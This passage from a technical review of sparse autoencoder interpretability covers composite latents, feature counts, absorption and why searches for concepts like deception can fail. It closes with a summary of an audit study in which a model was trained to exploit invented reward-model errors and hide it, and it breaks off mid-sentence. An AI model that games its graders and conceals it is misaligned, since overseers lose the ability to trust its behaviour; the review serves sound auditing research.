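| Success rate in changing | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms | Country facts, best single latent |
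|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (China → Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% | 83% |
| The relation (capital → language) | 93% | 98% | 23% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% | 75% |

Deng and colleagues report that the most influential China modules were identical for the capital and currency questions. If the dictionary had stored "capital of China" and "currency of China" as composites, these modules should have differed, so the SAE latents seem to be mostly factored for this pair of attributes.

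The researchers selected modules in a way that favoured this outcome, though. For country facts, they chose modules whose removal changed the answer in the most compositional way, for example from Beijing to the capital of another country. They also defined the China module as the part that all questions about China had in common, which removes any latent specific to one question. This is a sensible way to filter out composites, but we can't tell from the success rates how many there were before filtering.

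For verb forms, Deng and colleagues got the best results with modules specific to each combination of verb and task. Composites could explain this, but so could the lack of a general "past tense" module in the model. Some module labels were also doubtful. Steering towards the past tense of "sink" produced "sought" from one verb and "slid" from another, and they suggest that the module may represent words beginning with "s".

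The modules' advantage over single latents isn't evidence of composites either, because a module spans many layers and suppressing it removes a concept in many places at once. A single latent acts at one layer, and later layers may still receive the concept from elsewhere.

### A transformer with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of a language model, so researchers can't say exactly what a graph of latents gets wrong. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small transformer on an artificial task and first working out its circuit with other methods. *Investigating Relational Composition* gives a longer account of the same project.

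Each prompt lists five to eight facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity, as in "Alice lives in Paris". The prompt ends with a relation and a first entity, and the network has to supply the second entity. The network has two layers with two attention heads each, and it solves the task perfectly.

At the end of each fact, one head in the first layer writes an address, which identifies the first entity and the relation. The other head writes the answer. The second layer compares the address in the question with those of the facts and copies the answer from the one that matches. The address is almost exactly a sum,

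address ≈ average + entity part + relation part,

which explains 99.8% of the variance between the 1,000 possible pairs. To check that the network uses it, the researchers copied the target's address onto a different fact. The network became undecided between the two answers. When they also corrupted the original address, it switched firmly to the wrong fact.

They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average. At the output of the address head, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. For each entity and each relation, the researchers found the latent that identified it best and computed its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The scores averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, although a linear probe identified both without error. After the outputs of the two heads were added, the best latents averaged only 0.195 for complete addresses but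 0.958 for answers.

The SAE's F1 score of 0.195 on complete addresses needs careful interpretation, because a perfectly factored dictionary would probably score about as low. The probes' chance level suggests 100 entities, which would leave ten relations. A perfect latent for Alice would then fire on all ten addresses that involve her, and its F1 score for any one of them would be 0.18. The scores for entities and relations are more informative. A factored dictionary would score 1 on both, while a dictionary with one latent per address, which the SAE had just enough room for, would score 0.18 on entities and 0.02 on relations. The SAE at the address head scored between these two.

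This matters for the circuit because the second layer's comparison adds a match on the entity to a match on the relation, so a fact about Alice with the wrong relation gets a partial score and only the right fact gets the full score. Separate latents for entities and relations would make this sum visible. One latent per address would hide it inside the node, and a mixture of partial latents would probably spread it over many small edges. *Investigating Relational Composition* connects the result to what Wattenberg and Viégas call dark matter, information that a network uses but a search for meaningful directions misses. It does not claim a full example, since the SAEs did find parts of the structure.

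SAEs did better in a different toy transformer, which represents the order of two inputs by how strongly each is present, without a separate direction for order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found latents whose strength tracked the order. A graph that shows only which latents are active would miss the order, so in such cases the diagram should also show how strongly they fire.

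### Whether the effects of latents add up

Readers can take a circuit diagram as a sum of its parts, with each latent raising or lowering the output by a set amount. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, from October 2026, measures how well such addition works. For each prompt, the researchers take the 16 strongest latents and remove a random selection of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They record a behaviour of the language model, such as its preference for the correct verb form, and repeat this for 384 selections. They then fit an additive model, in which each latent has one fixed effect and the effects are summed. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in behaviour that the additive model does not explain. A second version also allows an effect for each pair of latents.

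Across three language models and six behaviours, the typical residual ranged from about 1.5% to 8%, so simple addition explained most of the behaviour. Including pairs still helped in all 18 settings, and it raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour from 0.9782 to 0.9959 on selections not used for fitting.

The residuals were usually higher in early layers. For simple copying in GPT-2 small, they fell from 30% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10, partly because fewer layers remain in which effects can interact. A diagram that starts near the input therefore has to account for more interactions, and its list of individual contributions is less trustworthy.

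The researchers also compared the SAE's latents with random mixtures, which they made by rotating the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that cover the same space and have the same total. The latents had lower residuals than the mixtures in all 18 settings, though the difference ranged from large (0.022 against 0.120 for verb agreement in Mistral-7B) to negligible (0.0646 against 0.0656 for comparing numbers in the same model). This is good evidence that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that they are the best units, because a composite dictionary and a factored one could both beat a random mixture.

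The additive model worked much less well for steering. In the test with the 16 published steering directions, it left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%. These directions act at 16 different layers and add something new to the activation, whereas the other tests only remove what the model had put in. The size of a change also matters. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

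The residual is not a reliable way to detect composites, because it can be zero even when they are present. The paper proves that if everything after the activation is linear, the residual is zero for any set of latents. This applies to the unit that reads only red, whose residual is zero with both the factored and the composite dictionary, even though the composite graph is misleading.

The composite dictionary even scores better on this measure for the unit *u*, which fires only for red squares. Suppose each latent active on a red square is removed independently with probability 1/2. In the factored dictionary, *u* is 1 only if both "red" and "square" remain, which happens a quarter of the time. Its variance is 3/16, of which 1/16 comes from the interaction between the two latents, so the residual is 1/3. The composite dictionary has only one latent to remove, so the effect is trivially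 additive and the residual is zero, because the interaction between colour and shape is now inside the node.

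## Why does the number of latents not give the number of concepts?

A complete list of a model's features might let researchers verify claims that no finite set of tests can establish. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier hopes that such a list could help verify that "a model will never lie". Researchers could try to use an SAE's dictionary as this list, but they choose the number of latents before training, so the dictionary's length mostly reflects that choice. To work out the number of concepts from the number of latents, they would have to know how many latents each concept takes up, and composites make that number vary widely between concepts.

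### Sums and products

For two attributes with *m* and *n* values, a factored dictionary needs *m* + *n* latents, and a composite one needs up to *m* × *n*. The difference is small at first and then grows quickly:

| Attributes | Factored | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 | 9 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | 20 | 100 |
| 3 attributes with 10 values each | 30 | 1,000 |

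Even the factored count isn't fixed. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, and the decoder offset is *b* + *c*, a blue circle. Two latents, one adding *r* − *b* and the other *s* − *c*, can then rebuild all four activations exactly. The offset removes the need for one latent per attribute, so three colours and three shapes need only four latents. The same nine activations can also be described exactly with six latents (one for each colour and each shape) or nine (one for each combination).

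A count can also be wrong in both directions at once, by including combinations of values and leaving out the values themselves. Someone who counts the nine composite latents will get nine concepts, none of which is "red", "square" or any of the other four single values. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a similar case in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on a small language model. The dictionary has one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in text about poetry, but none for prepositions in general.

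The last row of the table describes a dictionary with room for only 300 of the 1,000 combinations. It would have ten times as many latents as there are values, but 700 combinations would still have no latent. A colour that appeared only in rare combinations could be missing from the dictionary altogether.

### Moving latents from a large dictionary to a small one

If a larger dictionary only recombined the contents of a smaller one, its additional latents would bring no new information. Leask and colleagues test this with SAE stitching, which moves latents between two SAEs trained on the same layer:

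1. For each latent in the larger SAE, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
2. If this similarity is below a threshold, they call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE. The reconstruction error should fall, because the smaller SAE was missing this information.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, they call it a reconstruction latent. Adding it would write the same content twice, so they swap it for the latents it resembles. To decide what to swap, they link every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose similarity exceeds the threshold, and exchange each connected group as a whole.

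They chose the threshold by adding latents one at a time from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and more similar ones tended to raise it. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4.

In the example with three colours and three shapes, adding "red square" to the factored dictionary would make it rebuild a red square as 2*r* + 2*s*, raising the squared error from 0 to 2. "Red square" is linked to both "red" and "square" because it has a similarity of 0.71 with each. The other composites are linked to their colour and shape in the same way, so all fifteen latents form one group. Replacing the six single latents with the nine composites keeps the error at 0 and lowers L0 from 2 to 1. Feature splitting would produce a simpler group, with "punctuation" on one side and "comma", "full stop" and "question mark" on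 the other.

In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had a low similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE. For example, one fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than usual, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. Adding all the low-similarity latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two. So a good part of the larger dictionary was new, and composites can't account for all of its growth.

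Most of the other 879 latents presumably repeat content from the smaller SAE in some form. Some had split from a single latent in the smaller SAE, and others resembled several of its latents, as "red square" does. Leask and colleagues interpret the second kind as composition but don't report how many there were.

They repeated the procedure in steps up to 12,288 latents, and again found both novel and reconstruction latents. The swaps almost always lowered L0. They also trained larger SAEs, up to 98,304 latents:

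| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% |

A falling error doesn't prove that each new latent stands for a new concept. The error never levels off, as it might if the SAEs had run out of features to find. But L0, the average number of latents active per input, stays almost the same from 3,072 latents upwards. If one composite latent replaces two single ones, the SAE can activate another latent without raising L0, and the error falls even though the dictionary contains no new attribute.

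The threshold probably misclassifies some composites. A latent that combines three equally strong attributes has a similarity of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as novel under the 0.7 rule even if the smaller SAE already had all three. A composite in which red is twice as strong as square has a similarity of 0.89 with "red" and 0.45 with "square", so it would be linked only to "red" and look like a split. Measuring the change in error for each latent would catch the first mistake but not the second.

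### Splits and echoes

Dictionaries grow through feature splitting as well as through composites. In an example that Leask and colleagues take from Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary has three, which fire on letters, on digits and on encoded text. All three are real subtypes, but base64 in general no longer has a latent, so counting latents gives three concepts when there are arguably four.

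Another reason is that a model may keep several copies of the same concept. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, and a matrix *A* moves the copied features, which they call echo features, into other directions. Suppose the model has *m* concepts with directions *v*₁ to *v*ₘ. If *A* is roughly random, the directions *Av*₁ to *Av*ₘ are nearly perpendicular to the originals, and a good SAE will find 2*m* latents. A layer that combines three tokens in this way would produce 3*m*.

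Composites can inflate the number of latents far more than echoes do. If each of 1,000 concepts has one latent and one echo, there are 2,000 latents, but a latent for every pair of current and previous concepts would give a million. An echo can still be a good latent. "This word is French" and "the previous word was French" are different facts, and a model may need to represent both, but counting them as two concepts is a mistake.

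Wattenberg and Viégas call their argument conjectural and suggest a way to test it. If a single matrix mapped many latents onto other latents, that would be strong evidence of echoes and would also show which latents belong together.

They mention the preposition latents when discussing a different mechanism, in which a model multiplies two sets of features instead of adding them. The model itself could then have up to *m*² directions, one for each pair of features. If the small language model does this, the SAE correctly gives prepositions in poetry their own latent.

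### Many latents on one curve

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite work in which GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a cycle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask how many latents an SAE uses to represent such a shape. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle of radius 1. Four latents can cover the circle, but the total loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens more.

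The reason is the same as for red squares. With four evenly spaced latents, representing a point halfway between two neighbors takes both, with a total strength of 1.41. With eight latents the total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Each additional latent lowers the total a little without adding a concept.

A common feature that forms a curve or surface can therefore take latents away from rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE that distributes its latents to minimise the loss. The most common feature was a curve or surface, and the loss on it fell only slowly as latents were added. Every other feature was a simple on/off feature that needed one latent. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the most common one.

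Whether this happens in real SAEs is an open question. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the loss soon stopped improving and the SAEs no longer tiled the shape. They think this may be their most important observation, because activations in real models may well vary in both. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) analyses 844 SAEs across all layers of two Gemma 2 models and finds that the geometry of the activations predicts how quickly the error falls as dictionaries grow. So curved structure seems to matter for real dictionaries, but this result doesn't show that many latents share one curve.

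The cosine similarity between decoder directions can help distinguish tiling from composition. When 24 latents tile a circle evenly, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Two composites that share one of their two equally weighted attributes have a similarity of about 0.5.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE found the model's own list of features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

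Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Unshared latents weren't necessarily noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1.

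Training more SAEs doesn't quickly complete the list of features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each SAE still appeared in none of the others. That is roughly 103,000 latents in total, over three times as many as a single SAE contains.

However, adding these 103,000 to the number of concepts would be a mistake. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. The latents in that 10% mattered little for reconstruction, and many responded to spelling, such as words containing "cran".

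The directions of these unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs reliably found the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. If two SAEs describe the same plane with different sets of directions, pooling their latents counts the plane twice. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

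Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. With an L1 penalty, 81% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and 0.3% in almost none, though these SAEs explained less of the variance. Leask and colleagues, who also used an L1 penalty, found close matches for 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size.

SAEs trained with different seeds can agree closely on their latents and still give the wrong count. Suppose researchers train TopK SAEs with four latents on the example with two colours and two shapes, with *k* = 1 and the decoder offset fixed at zero. The best solution is the four composites, so every successful run would find the same four latents, and none would find "red". Checking whether a latent reappears with every seed is still useful, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights have few such latents, but this check can't distinguish a composite from a single attribute.

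### The case for a fixed set of features

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. But *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, reports that larger dictionaries found more of the moderately common features consistently in synthetic data with 50,000 clusters.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of a fixed set of basic features, or atoms. In their theory, a small SAE finds the most common atoms, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. They treat composites and splits as signs that the SAE has too few latents or is allowed to use too few at a time.

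A proof shows that if every activation is a sum of at most *K* atoms, then under certain conditions no other dictionary can rebuild all activations exactly with fewer than *K* active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least 2*K* active ones.

The theorem does not apply to the example with coloured shapes, where the composite dictionary is exact and uses one latent instead of two. It requires the strengths of atoms that are active together to vary freely, whereas every red square in the example is exactly *r* + *s*. If the model also produced 2*r* + *s* and *r* + 3*s*, a single "red square" direction could match only one of these ratios. The dispute therefore depends partly on how independently the strengths of attributes vary in real activations. Composites should do best with attributes that are simply present or absent.

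Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.

Peng and colleagues set the threshold for a match at 0.7, so "red" in a small dictionary could match "red square" in a larger one, at 0.71. But they also compared when latents fire. With three colours and three shapes, the firing of "red" and "red square" has a correlation of only 0.5, which is too low to count as a match. By this stricter measure, 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other, which is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't just replace broad latents with narrower ones.

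Peng and colleagues also found cases in which a broad latent disappeared and came back. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of four prefixes, "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still fired on all the "ah" examples but on only 24% to 39% of the examples for the other prefixes, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a latent for the letter "a" again fired on at least 93% of each group. When they allowed the smaller SAEs to use more latents at a time (a higher L0), this drop disappeared. Whether a count includes "a" can therefore depend on L0 as well as on the size of the dictionary.

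These results concern embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the internal layers of language models as a natural next step. Even if the theory holds there, it doesn't give the true number of atoms, which they describe as unknown and probably very large.

### What a number of features could mean

There appears to be no published estimate of how many features a particular language model uses. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculate how many a layer could hold. They assume that at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, and that an inner product must recover each one to within a small error. The layer then needs a number of neurons that grows roughly as

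*k*² · log *m*

The logarithm means that doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features the layer can store. The *k*² comes from interference, because every active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others. When more features are active together, the vector that reads one feature has to be closer to perpendicular to the directions of the others, though the directions themselves can still be similar to one another.

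This is an upper limit on how many features a layer can store, and a model may store far fewer. The formula also doesn't distinguish single concepts from combinations. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, it would allow a layer to store either 20 separate features or all 100 combinations.

For ten colours and ten shapes, there are at least four defensible counts of the concepts. There are two attributes, 20 values and 100 combinations, and 18 directions are enough to rebuild every activation once the decoder offset supplies one colour and one shape. Whether 20 or 100 describes the model better depends on whether its later layers use single values or combinations.

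The number of concepts also depends on how we count nested categories. In one SAE with 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent covers a broader category than the other. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, which could be counted as one concept, three, or something in between.

Any count based on SAEs also depends on how similar two latents must be to qualify as the same. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for their two embedding models, about 11,000 features matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5.

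## When does a search for a concept fail although the model represents it?

An auditor usually needs to know whether a model represents a particular concept, such as deception, rather than how many concepts it represents. Composite latents can make this hard to find out too, because the dictionary may contain the concept only in combination with others, and may lack some of those combinations.

### How an auditor searches a dictionary

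The quickest way for an auditor to look for a concept such as deception in a model is to search the labels of SAE latents for "deception", "lying" and similar words. Language models have written these labels for the latents of many public SAEs.

The auditor can also start from examples, by running the model on a deceptive text and looking at the latents that fire most strongly. With a set of deceptive texts and a set of honest ones, the auditor can rank latents by the difference between their average firing strengths on the two sets.

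Finally, the auditor can train a probe that combines several latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) rank latents by this difference, keep the top 16 or 128, and train a simple classifier on their firing strengths.

Someone who searches a dictionary for a deception latent and finds none might argue that the model doesn't represent deception, and so can't be planning to deceive anyone. This argument assumes that the dictionary has a latent for every concept the model represents, and that the search would find it. Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, thinks many people were excited about SAEs because they saw them as a step towards this kind of argument, an approach known as "enumerative safety". He doesn't rely on this approach himself. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version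 should already be useful.

### One concept in ten contexts

Suppose a model has a direction *d* for deception, and deception occurs equally often in ten contexts, such as sales pitches, diplomacy and poker. The contexts have directions *c*₁ to *c*₁₀, so an honest sales pitch has the activation *c*₁ and a deceptive one has *c*₁ + *d*. The dictionary has a latent for each context and a composite latent for each deceptive version, but no latent for deception alone.

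The best single latent then fires on only 10% of deceptive texts, so a detector that relies on it misses the other 90%. Its label may also omit deception, because a labelling model may name only the more noticeable attribute and label the "deceptive sales pitch" latent "sales pitches".

If each of the ten labels had an independent 20% chance of mentioning deception, a text search would find at least one of the latents 89% of the time, but only two of the ten on average. The chance of finding none is probably higher in practice, because a labelling model that misses deception in one context may miss it in all of them.

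A search by example finds only the composites for the contexts in the examples. If the examples cover all ten contexts, each composite fires at √2 on only a tenth of the deceptive texts. Its average difference is then 0.14, compared with 1 for a latent that represents deception alone, so many irrelevant latents could rank above the composites.

Kantamneni and colleagues score latents by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best composite in the illustration has an AUC of only 0.55, because it gives a score of zero to 90% of deceptive texts and to all honest ones. In one of their datasets, made up of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that fires mostly on punctuation reached 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A similar flaw in an auditor's examples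 could give an irrelevant latent a higher AUC than all ten composites.

A probe can detect every case of deception by adding up the ten composites, but only if its training examples cover all ten contexts. If they cover only six, the composites for the other four never fire during training, so the probe gives them no weight and can't detect deception in those contexts.

A probe trained on the activations themselves doesn't have this problem. If each deceptive text has an honest counterpart in the same context, the average difference between their activations is exactly *d*, because the context's contribution cancels. A probe that uses this direction works in all ten contexts even if its training examples came from only six of them.

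### A concept too rare for its latents

Suppose that a concept is present in 1 of every 100,000 tokens, spread evenly over 20 contexts. A composite latent for one of these contexts would fire once in 2 million tokens. A billion training tokens would contain 10,000 examples of the concept but only 500 for each composite. A latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens and improves the reconstruction equally each time would lower the average loss 2,000 times as much as one of these composites. The SAE may therefore never learn the composites.

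Even if it learns the composites, they are difficult to label, because a sample of 10 million tokens would contain only about five examples of each.

However, this calculation leaves out a single latent for the concept, which would fire in all 20 contexts and so be useful 20 times as often as any one composite. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, adding this general latent would lower the loss more than adding a composite. Rarity can therefore hide the concept completely only if something makes the general latent unavailable or less useful.

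One possibility is that the model doesn't have a shared direction for the concept. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss representations that combine two vectors *x* and *y* by multiplication:

*r* = π(*xy*ᵀ)

Here *xy*ᵀ is a table of every entry of *x* times every entry of *y*, and π compresses this table into a vector of ordinary length. If *x* is a sum of features *v*ᵢ with strengths *a*ᵢ, and *y* a sum of features *v*ⱼ with strengths *b*ⱼ, then

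*r* = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ · π(*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ)

so every pair of features has its own direction. Before compression, the directions for "inspiring architecture" and "inspiring music" are perpendicular if "architecture" and "music" are. An SAE then has no common "inspiring" component to find, and a probe trained on inspiring architecture wouldn't detect inspiring music.

The dictionary could then miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is rare. Wattenberg and Viégas count this as one form of what they call dark matter. They are cautious about whether language models multiply features in this way, since the method doesn't obviously fit the architecture of deep networks. They also cite a study that looked for such mechanisms in CLIP, a model of images and text, and got largely negative results.

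The table compares the search methods, assuming that the model adds its features and that the dictionary has no general latent for the concept:

| Search | Ten composites in the dictionary | No composites in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Text labels | Finds only those whose labels mention the concept | Finds nothing |
| Latents active on examples | Finds those for the contexts in the examples | Finds only latents for the contexts or for accidental differences |
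| Probe over latents | Works if its training examples cover all ten contexts | Has nothing to combine |
| Ordinary probe on activations | Works, even in new contexts | Works if the auditor can supply examples |

In a real dictionary, many latents overlap slightly with any direction, so a probe over a large number of latents might still partly recover a concept that has no latent of its own.

### A latent with the right label and missing cases

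Absorption produces the same symptom as the ten-context illustration, even though the dictionary has a general latent. *A is for Absorption* studies this using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations and looked for the latent most similar to it in a published set of SAEs. The quality of the latents varied widely between SAEs, but no SAE did as well as the probes.

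One latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. A text search would find this latent, and its label would be correct for most words. But the latent doesn't fire on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the general latent does.

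The model uses the first-letter information in the "short" latent. Ablating this latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the S component from the latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model represented the first letter of "short", but in a latent that an auditor looking for first letters would have no reason to pick.

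In a small artificial example, a general feature was present in 25% of inputs and a more specific feature in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a latent for the general feature that fired only when the specific one was absent, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing the general feature.

The study found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its measure is conservative because it counts a case only if none of the letter's main latents fires and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

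This measure would not detect the ten composites in the illustration. It first adds latents to a probe as long as each new one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and counts them all as splits of one concept. With the ten composites, F1 rises from 0.18 with one latent to 0.33 with two and 1 with all ten. Even the tenth adds 0.05, so the measure would count ten splits and no absorption.

*Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure, but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. A latent with no false positives must therefore fire on more than 25% of the letter's cases. If a concept had four or more equally common contexts and only composite latents, it would count as missing by this standard.

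### When a noun gains an adjective

A search by example assumes that the latents active on a simple example will stay active in more complicated cases. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. In each of 200 sequences of phrases, they started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", and recorded which latents fired on the noun.

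If the dictionary represented each property separately, adding "yellow" should activate new latents without switching off those for "shovel". Instead, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing, and more stopped as the researchers added adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar across several SAE designs and in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The main results come from SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, unlike TopK SAEs, which have to drop a latent whenever they add one.

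Composites could cause these losses, because a "yellow shovel" latent would replace the one for "shovel", but the study does not identify the cause. Absorption would have the same effect. However, the losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption and in which Bussmann and colleagues also found fewer signs of composition. This is some evidence against either absorption or composites as the main cause.

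The model's representation of the noun may also change. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Where these latents stopped firing, around 80% were close to their firing threshold on the noun, so a small change in the activation could have switched them off.

The experiment with language models tests only whether the noun's latents survive. Bolik and colleagues used only artificial data for the full comparison between the latents for two combined features and those for each feature alone. The two sets mostly matched, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1. But each feature was present in 20% of inputs, independently of the others, so any given pair occurred together in only 4%. A composite therefore helps an SAE less here than in the example with coloured shapes, where every input has both a colour and a shape.

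The losses are a reason for auditors not to rely on a single simple example, but they don't show that the main latent for "shovel" disappears when the shovel is yellow. The lost latents had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that remained, so many of them may be ones an auditor wouldn't have used anyway.

### Probes on latents and probes on activations

Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding probes over SAE latents to a set of ordinary probing methods slightly lowered average performance. They tested the probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on held-out validation data, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. SAE probes did best on that data for 14 tasks. They also gave no overall advantage with few examples, unbalanced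 classes or mislabelled data. If dictionaries contained a clean latent for every concept, SAE probes should have done well, especially with few examples.

Eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples are more relevant to the ten-context illustration. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on these. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The researchers also tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

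This latent could be a composite of a meaning and a language, or it could represent just the English words, which would make it a correct latent for a narrower concept. In either case, an auditor who tested it only in English would think it nearly perfect.

The researchers also checked whether the probes had failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the highest-ranked one. This raised the AUC on the shifted test data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. Both gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so they concluded that irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

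Their results also include a failure of text search. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. The latent itself seems fine, so composition isn't needed to explain this failure.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety. They tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts came from a different distribution than the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team describes as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both comparisons, so the two are not fully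 independent.

Researchers disagree about what these results show. Marks argues that even if SAEs decomposed activations perfectly, probes over latents might not generalise much better than ordinary ones, so the experiments don't test whether the decomposition is complete. A member of the DeepMind team replied that similar performance would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap implies the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. The team member also listed composition, absorption and missing features among the problems that had lowered the team's confidence in SAEs.

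Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an ordinary probe has an advantage because it can use everything in the activation, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The model's concept might also differ slightly from the benchmark's. An ordinary probe can fit the benchmark's definition, while a latent that matched the model's concept exactly would lose points.

So a gap between the two kinds of probe could come from composites, missing latents or a mismatch between definitions. Training an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction would help separate these explanations. If that probe did as well as one trained on the original activations, the dictionary would contain the necessary information, and the problem would be how the latents divide it up.

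### An audit that found its target

A search of latents did succeed in an exercise at Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the models that grade answers during training. They wrote documents describing 52 invented errors of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. It then exploited the other five as well.

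Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. For three of them, the decisive step was finding the invented documents in the training data:

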